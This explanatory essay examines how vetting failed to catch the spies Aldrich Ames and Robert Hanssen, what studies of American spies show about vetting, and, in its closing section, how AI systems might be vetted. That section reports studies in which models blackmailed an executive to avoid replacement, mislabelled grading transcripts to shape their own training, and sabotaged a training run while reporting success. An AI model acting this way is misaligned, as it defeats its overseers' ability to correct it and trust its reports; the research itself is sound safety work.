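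In the reinvestigation, completed on 12 April 1991, Ames's colleagues spoke frankly about open safes, long lunches, and a way of life his salary could not explain. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took the remark back because Ames did not fit the profile. The CIA officer who assessed the report decided it had no counterintelligence implications.

Ames took his polygraph test on the day the report was finished, so the examiner had not read it. To keep the test looking routine, the examiner did not ask about the house or the car. He asked whether Ames was concealing any financial difficulties. Ames said no, which may have been true by then, since his problem was explaining his wealth. He had prepared a notarised letter describing the house as a gift from his mother-in-law, but nobody asked him about it.

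Ames reacted to a polygraph question about concealing contacts with foreign nationals, and after several hours the examiner stopped the test. Four days later Ames passed with a different examiner. The first examiner wrote in the file that he was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

In July a CIA officer in Bogotá made the first inquiry into Rosario's family in Colombia. Using very limited information, he reported that they were well connected and financially stable. Ames had passed a polygraph, and the report appeared to support his story. The investigators put their inquiry into him on hold.

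Nobody had effectively limited Ames's access in the meantime. Managers who wanted him out of the Soviet division moved him to the Counterintelligence Center in October 1990, where he could learn about American double agents. His new superiors had heard of the suspicions but thought they could manage the risk.

### How investigators caught Ames

In 1991 the CIA and the FBI formed a joint team to find out who had betrayed the sources lost in 1985 and 1986. The team identified 198 CIA employees with access to the cases and gave 29 of them priority. In spring 1992 it resumed the financial inquiry into Ames, this time using a law that let it obtain bank and credit card records. He and Rosario were charging as much as $30,000 a month to their cards.

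The records also showed that Ames had made large cash deposits on the next business day after several of his meetings with Chuvakhin. Very few innocent people would show that pattern, although many deposit cash and meeting Soviet officials was part of Ames's job.

According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, investigators could have found this match in 1987 or 1988. Only about 40 CIA employees had broad access to the lost cases, and the bank and meeting records already existed. But the CIA and FBI did not investigate together, and the CIA did not pass on the 1989 tip, although it had agreed in 1988 to tell the FBI promptly about such concerns.

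The agencies had also kept finding other explanations for the losses. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA officer who had sold secrets to the KGB, could account for some. A Marine guard suspected of letting the KGB into the Moscow embassy seemed to account for others, until investigators concluded that he had not let them in. The KGB added to the confusion by spreading false reports that blamed the losses on careless methods.

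The FBI opened a full investigation of Ames in 1993. Agents searched his office, his rubbish and his home, where they found computer files about his dealings with the Russians. They arrested him on 21 February 1994 because he was about to travel to Moscow on CIA business. Since April 1985 he had spent at least $1.4 million, about four times his take-home pay. He received a life sentence.

### What the FBI did not check about Hanssen

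Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) describes him as a mediocre agent with unusual computer skills. According to the review, he spied during three periods, and the FBI checked on him very little in those periods.

| Date | Hanssen's spying | Checks on him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | None | Background investigation and interviews on joining | Passed |
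| November 1979–spring 1981 | Sells secrets to Soviet military intelligence | None | Stops after his wife finds out |
| October 1985–December 1991 | Sells secrets to the KGB | A relative's report to the FBI in 1990 | Supervisor takes no action |
| July 1993 | Approaches a Russian officer, who turns him away | Investigation after a Russian protest | FBI does not identify him |
| 1996 | None known | His only reinvestigation | Passed despite warning signs |
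| 1999–February 2001 | Sells secrets to Russian intelligence | None until late 2000 | Arrest |

Hanssen's private life showed few of the warning signs that Ames's had. He had six children, attended Mass daily, held strongly anti-communist views and had no drinking or gambling problem. He spent some of his Soviet money on a Mercedes and jewels for a stripper, but his colleagues thought he was frugal and rather strange.

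The FBI never gave Hanssen a polygraph test in his 20 years of counterintelligence work. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division proposed random testing, but the FBI's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. That fear was reasonable, because spies are so rare that screening can flag many innocent employees for each spy it catches. But the FBI did not subject Hanssen to other strong checks instead.

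The FBI also never asked Hanssen for a detailed statement of his finances. He kept up to $100,000 at a time in a gym bag in his bedroom closet and put other KGB cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. He told the inspector general that a meaningful financial disclosure requirement would have deterred him more than any other measure. Executive Order 12968 introduced such a requirement in 1995 for people with access to especially sensitive information. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI's Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* reports that the FBI violated a presidential order on financial disclosure.

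Mark Wauck, the brother of Hanssen's wife, was also an FBI agent. In August 1990 he heard that she had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, and he reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General concluded that Wauck had said enough to justify some follow-up, but no rule required the supervisor to pass the information on.

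When the FBI finally reinvestigated Hanssen in 1996, its investigators could not see his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They did not interview him, and they spoke mainly to references he had supplied. They still found several warning signs, but nobody resolved them. He is not known to have been spying at the time, so even a careful review might have found only old evidence, but there was plenty of it, including his bank deposits and his record of mishandling secrets.

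### The searches nobody read

Hanssen's security violations were often visible. In 1992 he broke into colleagues' computers and took Soviet counterintelligence documents, then reported the break-in as a demonstration of poor security. His managers accepted this explanation. While he was working at the State Department, technicians found a password-breaking program on his FBI computer. He said he had needed it to connect a colour printer, and nobody disciplined him. According to *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002), Earl Pitts, another FBI spy, mentioned the 1992 break-in to investigators in 1997. The FBI did not follow this up because it already knew about the incident.

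The commission, led by former FBI and CIA director William Webster, was struck by how little skill Hanssen's thefts required. He photocopied documents, walked into meetings uninvited and collected secrets over lunch. Before one delivery he "grabbed the first thing" he could find.

From 1995, Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at the State Department. In six years there, he received no performance evaluation, and his duties took only a few hours a day. His office computer was connected to the Automated Case Support system, the FBI's main electronic store of case files. He used the system to collect secrets for Moscow and to check whether the FBI was investigating him. He ran thousands of improper searches, including repeated searches for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians.

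The system recorded these searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone had been accused. Some loyal agents may have looked themselves up out of curiosity, but few would have kept doing so while also searching for the same suburban hiding places. That pattern would have given an auditor a much better reason to question Hanssen than a polygraph reaction or a large cash deposit alone.

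### Brian Kelley

After Ames's arrest, the agencies could not explain some of their losses, so the FBI looked for another spy. It assumed early on that the spy worked at the CIA, and settled on Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer. The inspector general's public summary does not name Kelley.

Some of the evidence against Kelley fitted him by coincidence. He had worked on the case of Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying, whom the KGB had warned in 1989. The FBI rightly believed that the spy it was hunting had betrayed that investigation, but that spy was Hanssen. Kelley also jogged in a Virginia park where the KGB had exchanged packages with Hanssen. When FBI agents secretly searched Kelley's home, they found a map of his running route, marked with times, and mistook it for a spy's plan.

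In November 1998 the FBI sent a man with a foreign accent to Kelley's door. The visitor warned him that the authorities knew he was a spy and offered him a way to escape. Kelley reported the visit the next day. He also reportedly passed a polygraph. Investigators took his calm behaviour as evidence of how skilled he was, which left an innocent man almost no way to clear himself.

Agents confronted Kelley in August 1999 and questioned members of his family. The CIA kept him on leave until after Hanssen's arrest. In a 70-page report to the Justice Department, the FBI presented him as a major spy and asked whether prosecutors could charge him. The report did not mention that several senior FBI managers doubted the case.

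The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General thought Kelley was an understandable first suspect given the information available, but it criticized the investigators because they would not reconsider when years of searching produced no conclusive evidence. During the search for the spy who proved to be Hanssen, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees until late 2000, although some evidence pointed to someone inside the FBI. The mistaken focus on Kelley therefore also helped Hanssen remain undetected.

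Hanssen found the investigation in the case system in spring 1999 and learned Kelley's name within a day. He said he decided to warn the Russians in order to save Kelley. He also had heavy debts, and that summer he offered to work for the Russians again.

In 2000 the FBI reportedly paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for material from the KGB's file on the spy, which showed that it had suspected the wrong man. The material included a recording of a telephone call. Agents expected to hear Kelley, but recognised Hanssen's voice. Hanssen's fingerprints were also on a plastic bag that came with the file.

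The FBI gave Hanssen a job at headquarters so it could watch him. It arrested him on 18 February 2001 after he left a package under a footbridge in a Virginia park, and he later received a life sentence. The FBI cleared Kelley, who returned to work at the CIA.

### Missing checks, poor checks and sound checks

Vetting failed in different ways in the two cases. Hanssen mostly avoided checks because the FBI did not carry them out, while Ames faced many more, several of which the CIA did badly.

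| Type of failure | Ames | Hanssen |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Bag searches at the exit; financial checks in Colombia in 1984 | Polygraph; financial disclosure; routine review of computer searches |
| Check done badly | 1983 alcohol inquiry; 1986 and 1991 polygraphs; assessment of the 1991 reinvestigation | 1996 reinvestigation; response to Wauck's report |
| Check done properly that still missed him | 1990 credit check | 1976 background investigation |

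The checks in the last row worked as intended. The credit check correctly showed that the man paid his bills. When the FBI investigated Hanssen in 1976, he was an educated former police officer who had not yet spied for anyone. The inspector general found that he already had deep insecurities and a fascination with espionage, but these did not come out when he applied. Many loyal applicants are insecure and interested in espionage, so the FBI would have lost many good agents if it had rejected people for such traits.

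Some of the entries are debatable. The examiner in 1991 followed standard CIA practice when he ended an inconclusive test and called Ames back. If that procedure was sound, Ames's second test belongs in the last row. But calling it a poor check seems fairer, because the CIA had a detailed report on his spending and gave it to neither examiner.

A perfect reinvestigation every five years could have shortened the spying careers of Ames and Hanssen, but it would probably have come too late to save the many agents they betrayed early on. Ames named the most important sources he betrayed within two months of first approaching the KGB, almost a year before his 1986 polygraph. In 1985 Hanssen gave the KGB some of his most damaging information within two months of resuming his spying.

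Only deterrence or tighter limits on access could have prevented those early losses. Both men said they could have been deterred. Hanssen told investigators he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. Their statements deserve some caution, since a convicted spy has reason to blame his employer's weak security. Hanssen also took great risks, such as approaching a Russian officer in a garage in 1993 and saying he was from the FBI. Ames's claim is easier to believe for his first sale, which he planned carefully, than for the years after he had passed a polygraph test.

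### Reforms after Ames

The CIA's director, James Woolsey, reprimanded 11 current and former officers over the Ames case but dismissed nobody. The Senate committee found "gross negligence" and warned that another such betrayal was more likely if directors did not hold managers accountable. It recommended random searches at exits, controls on copying files to disks, and telling prospective supervisors when an employee was under suspicion.

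In May 1994 President Clinton ordered the CIA to put an FBI official in charge of its counterespionage group. In October Congress required agencies by law to refer signs of espionage to the FBI immediately. The earlier agreement between the CIA and the FBI had depended on CIA officers choosing to honour it. In 1995 Executive Order 12968 set rules on access to financial and travel records.

These changes addressed the delays in the Ames case fairly directly. An investigator who received a similar tip today would have clearer authority to obtain bank records and would have to involve the FBI sooner. The CIA also applied its polygraph tests more strictly, which added to its backlog of unresolved cases.

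### Reforms after Hanssen

The FBI learned little from the CIA's experience until it had a spy scandal of its own. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs found that agencies across the intelligence community tended to reform only after a spy had damaged them. It recommended a system for applying the lessons of one agency's failures to the others. It also recommended a single FBI security office reporting to the director, because eight headquarters divisions and 56 field offices then shared responsibility for security.

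After Hanssen's arrest, the FBI created a Security Division and added polygraph tests to its five-year reinvestigations. By June 2003 it said it was also giving polygraphs at random. Route Fifty's *FBI shakes up security in wake of IG report on spy* (2003) reports that the FBI also set up a force of full-time security officers. Agents had often done this work as an extra duty and were eager to give it up.

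In August 2003 the inspector general made 21 recommendations. The most unusual was for a permanent unit that would ask every day whether there was evidence of a spy inside the FBI, so that somebody would be responsible for considering a possibility that colleagues naturally dislike. Others covered annual financial disclosure, a central collection point for reports about employees, and stronger checks on people with unusually broad access. Route Fifty's *Auditors give FBI tech fixes mixed marks* (2007) describes a follow-up review that found security had improved but some recommendations had still not been carried out.

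Computer access was among the hardest problems to fix, partly because agents needed to share information. After the September 2001 attacks, FBI leaders removed some restrictions from the case system to help the investigation, essentially without consulting security staff. This opened material from secret intelligence wiretaps and searches to people across the FBI.

In 2003 the FBI told the inspector general that improving the old system's security would not be a smart business decision, because a replacement would begin arriving that December. The FBI abandoned that replacement in 2005 and did not put another one into full use until 2012, more than 11 years after Hanssen's arrest.

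## Why long vetting misses determined concealment

Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen each passed a background investigation years before selling any secrets. Two cases are too few to show how typical that is, but the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) has spent decades collecting more cases. The department founded the center in 1986, a year after the FBI arrested John Walker, a former Navy radioman who had sold codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years.

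*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) analysed 150 people who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947 – 2015* (Herbig, 2017) raised the number to 209. Both studies rely on public sources such as news reports, court papers and books, so they leave out uncaught spies and cases that remain classified.

### When people decide to spy

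Of the 209 people, 138 (66 per cent) already held a clearance when they began to spy, so there was no espionage to find when they were first cleared. Another 62 had no clearance, and the status of the other nine is unknown. The percentages below are calculated from Herbig's figures, which group people by when they began spying.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who began spying | 68 | 74 | 67 |
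| Already held a clearance | 75% | 68% | 55% |
| Aged 30 or older | 62% | 45% | 84% |
| Caught before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Herbig finds the decline in long spying careers heartening. Part of that decline may be an artifact of the data, which end in 2015 and so could not include someone who spied from 2008 until 2020.

Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that very few people apply for access intending to spy. Public records seldom establish when someone decided to spy, so an exact count is impossible, but the 209 known cases give a rough minimum of ten people who were already spying, or planning to, before they got the job or clearance they meant to use. Larry Chin was apparently working for the Chinese Communists before he joined the CIA in 1952. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, six years before she began a career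 in federal agencies, and she in turn recruited Ana Montes. Edward Buchanan, an Air Force student, planned in 1985 to sell secrets as soon as his clearance came through.

Ten people are about 5 per cent of the total, and even three times as many would be only one in seven. But planted agents may be better than others at avoiding capture, in which case the known cases understate their share. They can also do unusual damage. Chin, for example, spied at the CIA for more than 30 years.

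Interviews with spies also suggest that most turned after they were hired. In Project Slammer, which began in the 1980s, researchers for the intelligence agencies questioned about 30 imprisoned spies. Their 1990 interim report described people who thought they were special, felt they deserved better and saw no easier way out of their difficulties than spying. Prisoners have reasons to make themselves look sympathetic, and interviews with spies alone can't show how many loyal employees feel the same.

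The prospect of being vetted helped push Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer working on stealth aircraft, toward espionage. By 1984 his marriage had failed and his debts were growing. He feared that his next reinvestigation would expose the debts and that he would lose his job, so he offered documents to the Soviet Union. The FBI intercepted him.

Herbig and Wiskoff therefore recommended spending less of the vetting budget on applicants and more on people who already had access. Continuous vetting now does much of what they proposed. But at least six of the 150 went through vetting while they were already spying, so late decisions to spy don't explain why agencies missed them. James Clark had been spying for ten years when, in 1986, he lied about his communist past on an application and received a Secret clearance. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations despite lavish spending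 and conflicting stories about where the money came from.

David Boone, an Army codebreaker, lost his access in 1990 because reviewers noticed his debts. He could no longer obtain new secrets, but nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998.

### Warning signs that loyal people share

Most known spies had the kinds of problems investigators look for. Herbig and Wiskoff found at least one behaviour or condition covered by the adjudicative guidelines in 80 per cent of their cases. Debt had made 39 per cent willing to sell secrets, 27 per cent used illegal drugs, 27 per cent drank too much, and 18 per cent spent more than their known income could explain.

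An investigator also needs to know how many loyal employees have the same problems. Herbig and Wiskoff had no such figure for comparison, and they warn that these problems cannot by themselves predict espionage. Their figure for debt is especially hard to use because it covers only debts that led someone to offer secrets for sale, and an investigator cannot tell such a debt from any other before the offer.

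Personal crises raise the same difficulty. In the months before they tried to spy, 41 of the 150 people went through a divorce, a death in the family or some other upheaval. The researchers also counted engagements, new romances and house moves, and they concede that most people have some upset of this kind in any eight-month period.

Naturalised citizens made up 17 per cent of the spies but, by Herbig and Wiskoff's figure, only 3.8 per cent of the American population. If the cleared workforce had the same share of naturalised citizens as the population, and one cleared person in 100,000 were a spy, suspecting every naturalised employee would mean suspecting about 22,000 loyal people for each spy. The comparison is rough, because security officers may watch people with foreign ties more closely and so catch more of the spies among them.

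After an arrest, ordinary facts can look like warnings. Jonathan Pollard, a civilian Navy analyst who sold secrets to Israel, grew up in a family that worried about Israel's survival, as many loyal Americans do. Reporters search an arrested spy's past for such details but have no reason to search his colleagues' pasts. Similarly, the specialists who reviewed Bruce Ivins's medical records already knew that the FBI blamed him for the 2001 anthrax attacks.

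### Preparing for the checks

People who know what investigators look for can hide it. Cuban intelligence gave Velazquez and Montes practice polygraph tests in 1985. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst who spied for Cuba for about 30 years, usually memorised secrets or took notes. When he took a document home, he returned it the next morning. His wife Gwendolyn, who had no clearance, passed papers to Cuban agents by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket.

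Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor in Hawaii, had to report his contacts with foreigners. In 2011 he met a Chinese graduate student, and they later began an affair. He put a masculine version of her name on his disclosure forms, so he appeared to comply with the rule while hiding the affair.

Spies who work in security have another advantage. Bunn and Sagan note that Hanssen avoided transfers within the FBI that would have required a polygraph. Earl Pitts, another FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow from 1987 to 1992 and later moved into personnel security.

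An insider can sometimes get past security by taking advantage of a colleague's shortcut. In the mid-2000s Matthew Bunn visited a Russian nuclear institute where everyone leaving the vault area had to pass an American radiation detector and a less sensitive Russian one. Work in the next building set off the American detector on Thursdays, so staff switched it off, and any employee planning a theft would have known to choose that day.

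Preparation helps explain long spying careers more than it explains ordinary ones. Of the 209 people Herbig studied, 54 were stopped before they passed any information, and 58 began by contacting a foreign embassy, although newspapers have widely reported that the FBI watches embassies. Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin, took few precautions. He later recalled that people twice walked in on him while he was photographing secret documents, apologised for interrupting and left.

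### Trusted colleagues and ignored warnings

Carney, who spied for East Germany for years, had also told his supervisors that he was unhappy and that they should take away his clearance. They sent him to counselling but kept him in the job because he would have been hard to replace.

Bunn and Sagan argue that managers often assume disloyalty happens only in other organisations. When an agency regards its staff as an elite, it praises their loyalty to keep up morale, and its managers can come to believe the praise. People also tend to trust colleagues they like, a tendency psychologists call the halo effect.

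Their most dramatic example is the assassination of Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister. In June 1984 she ordered an assault on Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials strengthened her security against outside attackers, and some suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused, saying she could not claim to be secular if she removed people from one community. That October two of her Sikh guards, one of them a personal favourite, killed her.

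The case shows that a trusted guard can be dangerous, but the proposed remedy would have treated every Sikh guard as a suspect. American agencies made the same mistake when they treated gay employees as suspects. A two-person rule for every guard would have been fairer, though it might not have stopped these two guards, who conspired.

Bunn and Sagan also found widespread faith in background checks. They object that the checks often miss signs of trouble, and that a reliable employee may change, or may act because someone threatens his family. Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear plant before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992.

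Even obvious warnings may have no effect. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in November 2009. Removing him would have taken a lot of work, and the Army was short of officers with his skills. His superiors gave him good evaluations, partly because they would soon no longer have to deal with him. Some also feared that disciplining a Muslim officer for his opinions would look discriminatory.

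The FBI's counterterrorism task force in San Diego had found emails between Hasan and a suspected foreign terrorist. It asked its counterpart in Washington to investigate. An official there read Hasan's favourable evaluations and decided the emails were research. Each office thought the other was monitoring his later messages.

Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He told fellow union members that they were brothers but should "look out" if a holy war came. Apparently nobody reported him, although the rules required it. Yemeni authorities arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He is not known to have harmed any of the plants.

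Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97 per cent of the insiders had caused concern among supervisors or colleagues beforehand. This is strong evidence that people noticed something, but it doesn't show how many harmless employees also caused concern. Bunn and Sagan also chose their cases because security had failed, so the cases can show how warnings are lost or ignored but not how often this happens.

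Reports from colleagues sometimes work. Michael Allen, a Navy clerk in the Philippines, copied too many documents, spent freely and boasted about foreign agents. His co-workers reported him, and investigators filmed him stuffing secret papers into his clothes. But reporting a colleague is uncomfortable. In a national poll cited by Herbig and Wiskoff, about half of respondents said they would report a co-worker's security violation at once, and the rest said they would talk to the person first.

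### Repeating the same review

More frequent reviews seem an obvious answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one review has a 10 per cent chance of catching a spy. If five reviews are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.10)⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, or about 41 per cent

The reviews are not independent if the same deception works every time. A spy with a convincing story about his money may tell it to five investigators. The table compares three groups of spies. The first review catches 10 per cent of each group.

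| Spies' chances of being caught | After one review | After five reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Every spy has a 10% chance each time | 10% | 41% |
| One spy in five has a 50% chance each time, and the rest have none | 10% | 19% |
| One spy in ten always fails, and the rest never do | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the first review catches every spy that the reviews can catch, so the other four catch no more. Real spies probably fall between the extremes, but nobody has measured where.

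Repeated reviews also create more chances to wrongly flag loyal people. If each review independently flagged 2 per cent of them, five reviews would flag nearly 10 per cent at least once.

An earlier approval can make the next reviewer less suspicious. The official who looked into Hasan's emails relied on the Army's evaluations and so repeated the Army's mistake. A fifth interview about Hall's money would probably have helped less than a first look at his bank records, which he could not alter. Herbig and Wiskoff also favoured random reinvestigations, which give a spy less time to prepare.

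### How investigators caught known spies

Herbig recorded 258 mentions of how investigators detected the people in her study. Some cases involved several methods, so the table counts methods rather than people.

| Method | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 83 | 32% |
| Tip | 71 | 28% |
| Confession | 24 | 9% |
| Telephone tap | 19 | 7% |
| Offer to sell information | 18 | 7% |
| Other | 43 | 17% |

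These figures don't show what first drew attention to a spy. The FBI usually needs a reason to follow someone, and that reason may have come from a source it wants to protect. Herbig warns that official accounts can be vague or even doctored.

*Be Aware*, an undated article on Military.com, attributes about half of the arrests of cleared Americans to defectors or to sources inside the foreign intelligence service. It cites no data, but the claim fits several major cases. Pitts's former Russian handler identified him to the FBI, and a former Russian officer supplied the file that exposed Hanssen. Such sources are valuable because a spy who hides his activities from his employer cannot control what a foreign officer decides to sell.

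An arrested spy can also identify others. Montes told investigators about Velazquez in 2002, but by the time prosecutors charged Velazquez in 2004, she had moved to Sweden and could not be extradited.

Financial inquiries helped confirm the case against Ames, but many spies show little or no unexplained wealth. Of the 172 people whose payments Herbig could establish, 94 received nothing, either because the FBI stopped them before they were paid or because they spied for other reasons. Of the 84 people in the earlier study who spied mainly for money, about half bought things that seemed beyond their means, and investigators had less to notice about the others.

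Routine vetting plays a small part in this record. Herbig's "other" category includes suspicious polygraph results and financial analysis, along with police searches and documents captured in Iraq. Herbig and Wiskoff argue that finding spies is a job for counterintelligence officers, who ask different questions than the people who grant clearances.

### The spies vetting may have stopped

Defenders of vetting reasonably reply that a database of known spies contains only the people vetting failed to stop. It leaves out applicants who were rejected before they could steal anything, and employees who considered selling secrets but didn't because they feared the next reinvestigation. A study of the failures alone would make even a very effective system look bad.

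A few attempts to infiltrate the government have become public. Chinese intelligence officers paid Glenn Shriver, a young American, about $70,000 while he sought government jobs that would give him access to secrets. The FBI arrested him in 2010 after he applied to the CIA. Officials have not fully explained how they came to suspect him, so it's unclear how much the screening helped catch him.

People kept out of cleared jobs can sometimes still get access to secrets. Randy Jeffries had once held a clearance as an FBI clerk, but by 1985 he was working without one as a messenger for a company that transcribed classified testimony. He took secret pages home and offered them to Soviet officials. Of the 62 people in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began spying, 21 relied on an accomplice who had one.

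The share of spies without clearances rose from 18 per cent in the earliest group to 43 per cent in the latest. Vetting may have pushed foreign intelligence services towards people outside the system, but the database also now includes cases over export violations and unregistered work for foreign governments. Prosecutors have brought more of these cases, which often involve no classified information.

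Comparing periods is no easier. The number of Americans known to be spying peaked at 35 in 1985 and then fell. Over the next 15 years, the Defense Department cut the number of people with clearances from 4.3 million to 2.1 million, and the Soviet Union collapsed. The totals don't show how much of the fall came from better vetting.

A stronger study could compare lenient and strict adjudicators in an agency that assigned them similar cases at random. The lenient ones would approve some borderline applicants whom the strict ones would refuse. Researchers could then compare the later conduct of the people each group approved, and the difference would show what stricter decisions prevented.

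Espionage is too rare for researchers to test vetting well by comparing spy rates between groups. Suppose strict vetting cut the rate from two spies per 100,000 people to one. With a million people in each group, researchers would expect about 20 spies in one and ten in the other, and chance alone could produce a gap that large. They would also miss any spies who hadn't been caught. Security violations and arrests are common enough to study, but vetting that reduces them may not reduce espionage.

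Agencies could measure detection more directly by sending volunteers with invented histories through the process without telling the investigators. The results might not fully apply to real spies, who have more to lose than volunteers. An agency could estimate deterrence by announcing extra checks in randomly chosen offices and comparing later misconduct there with misconduct in other offices. No public study appears to have used any of these methods to estimate how much vetting reduces espionage.

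## Testing an AI system before it is trusted

Researchers can test AI systems in ways that agencies have not tested people. A developer can put thousands of copies of a system through the same test, or deliberately give one a hidden fault and see whether examiners find it. The results matter to intelligence agencies as well as companies. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would have AI co-workers in its analytic platforms within a couple of years to help draft key judgements, according to *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026). Somebody has to decide whether to give such a system access to secrets, much as an adjudicator decides about Dana Reyes.

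### From personnel checks to AI checks

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares security measures for human and AI insiders. Paul Martin is a former head of the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They divide security into measures an organisation takes before it trusts someone, measures it takes afterwards, and foundations such as leadership and governance.

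Their lists of measures to take after granting trust are almost the same for people and AI systems. Both include access controls, automated monitoring, reporting channels and the investigation of leads. Decommissioning an AI system takes the place of disciplining a person, and only exit procedures for departing staff have no AI counterpart. The similarity makes sense because a locked file keeps out both people and AI systems.

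Checks made before a person is trusted are harder to apply to AI systems. Martin and Mercer concede that none of the usual checks carries over directly, and they suggest analogies instead. The table uses their analogies, except for the interview, for which they suggest none. The last column adds a difficulty with each analogy.

| Check on a person | Nearest check on an AI system | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
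| Work history on a CV | Model card, a document describing a model's purpose and test results | The developer usually writes it |
| Criminal record | Reputation, or a future register of misconduct | An older version's misconduct may not apply to a newer one |
| Debts and suspect associates | Training data | The data are not a record of conduct |
| Personality tests | Similar questionnaires | Answers depend heavily on the prompt |
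| Mental health | Checks for declining performance | The cause may be an update the user doesn't know about |
| Security interview | Evaluation, a set of test tasks | The model may recognise the test |

A bank's record of Reyes's debts shows something she did, whereas training data, the text a model learns from, is more like a list of everything an applicant has ever read. No investigator will have such a list for Reyes. A developer may have the complete list for a model, but it is far too long to read and a poor guide to what the model will do. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that Claude, a family of models made by the American company Anthropic, learned from science fiction to expect bad behaviour from AI systems. They reached this explanation only after Claude had misbehaved in tests.

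Evaluations are more like a trial day at work than an interview. An evaluator gives a model a task and watches what it does, whereas an interviewer asks Reyes about her past. Martin and Mercer point out that repeated testing doesn't tire a model and that a thorough evaluation might take only a day. But a new model has no history to check the results against.

### Whether a language model can intend to deceive

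Martin and Mercer argue that a language model's misleading answers do not show "deceitful intent or scheming", because such models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. They compare a model to a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, rather than to a liar. In one of their examples, a model in a simulated trading firm acted on an insider tip and then hid its reasons from its manager. They say the model missed what is obvious to most employees, that it is best to do what the management says. That may explain the trade but not the concealment, since a trader who had not grasped that management disapproved would have had no reason to hide anything.

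Martin and Mercer have not been entirely consistent on AI deception. In January 2025, their RUSI commentary *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* reported that some models were already capable of "scheming". That October, in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) repeated the claim that models lack deceitful intent. By then, Anthropic had published an experiment in which models blackmailed an executive. Martin and Mercer called the test contrived but accepted that it showed "unethical strategic reasoning".

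If intent requires consciousness, no test of behaviour can show whether a model intends to deceive, but a security officer can still test whether its false statements depend on what they would achieve. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* by asking models to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4 per cent of the time. When the prompt reversed the consequence, the figure fell to 3.3 per cent.

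The transcripts and the correct answer had not changed, so ordinary error cannot explain the difference. The instructions left some room for interpretation. With a stricter definition, the share of wrong labels from another Claude model, Mythos Preview, fell from 85.6 per cent to 6.7 per cent, mostly because it stopped giving a valid label. Models from other companies showed a much smaller effect, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

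In another of their simulations, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked at an AI laboratory and objected to a planned change to a model's training. It replaced a data file with zeros so that the change would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," it wrote in its reasoning. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while 11 other models did so once in a combined 220 runs. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached a decision, but in this case Gemini's actions matched what it wrote.

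This shows that an organisation cannot rule out planned deception on the ground that a model isn't conscious, though it doesn't show that a model is conscious. It also creates a practical problem for testing, because developers often use AI models to grade other models' tests.

### Blackmail in simulated companies

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes the experiment that Martin and Mercer called contrived. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies to see whether they would act against an employer that had given them only harmless goals.

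Each model played Alex, an AI system that managed a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. Its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was adopting a more global outlook. Kyle, a new executive, planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that shared this outlook. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail him. The table gives results for ten models.

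| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 51% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% |

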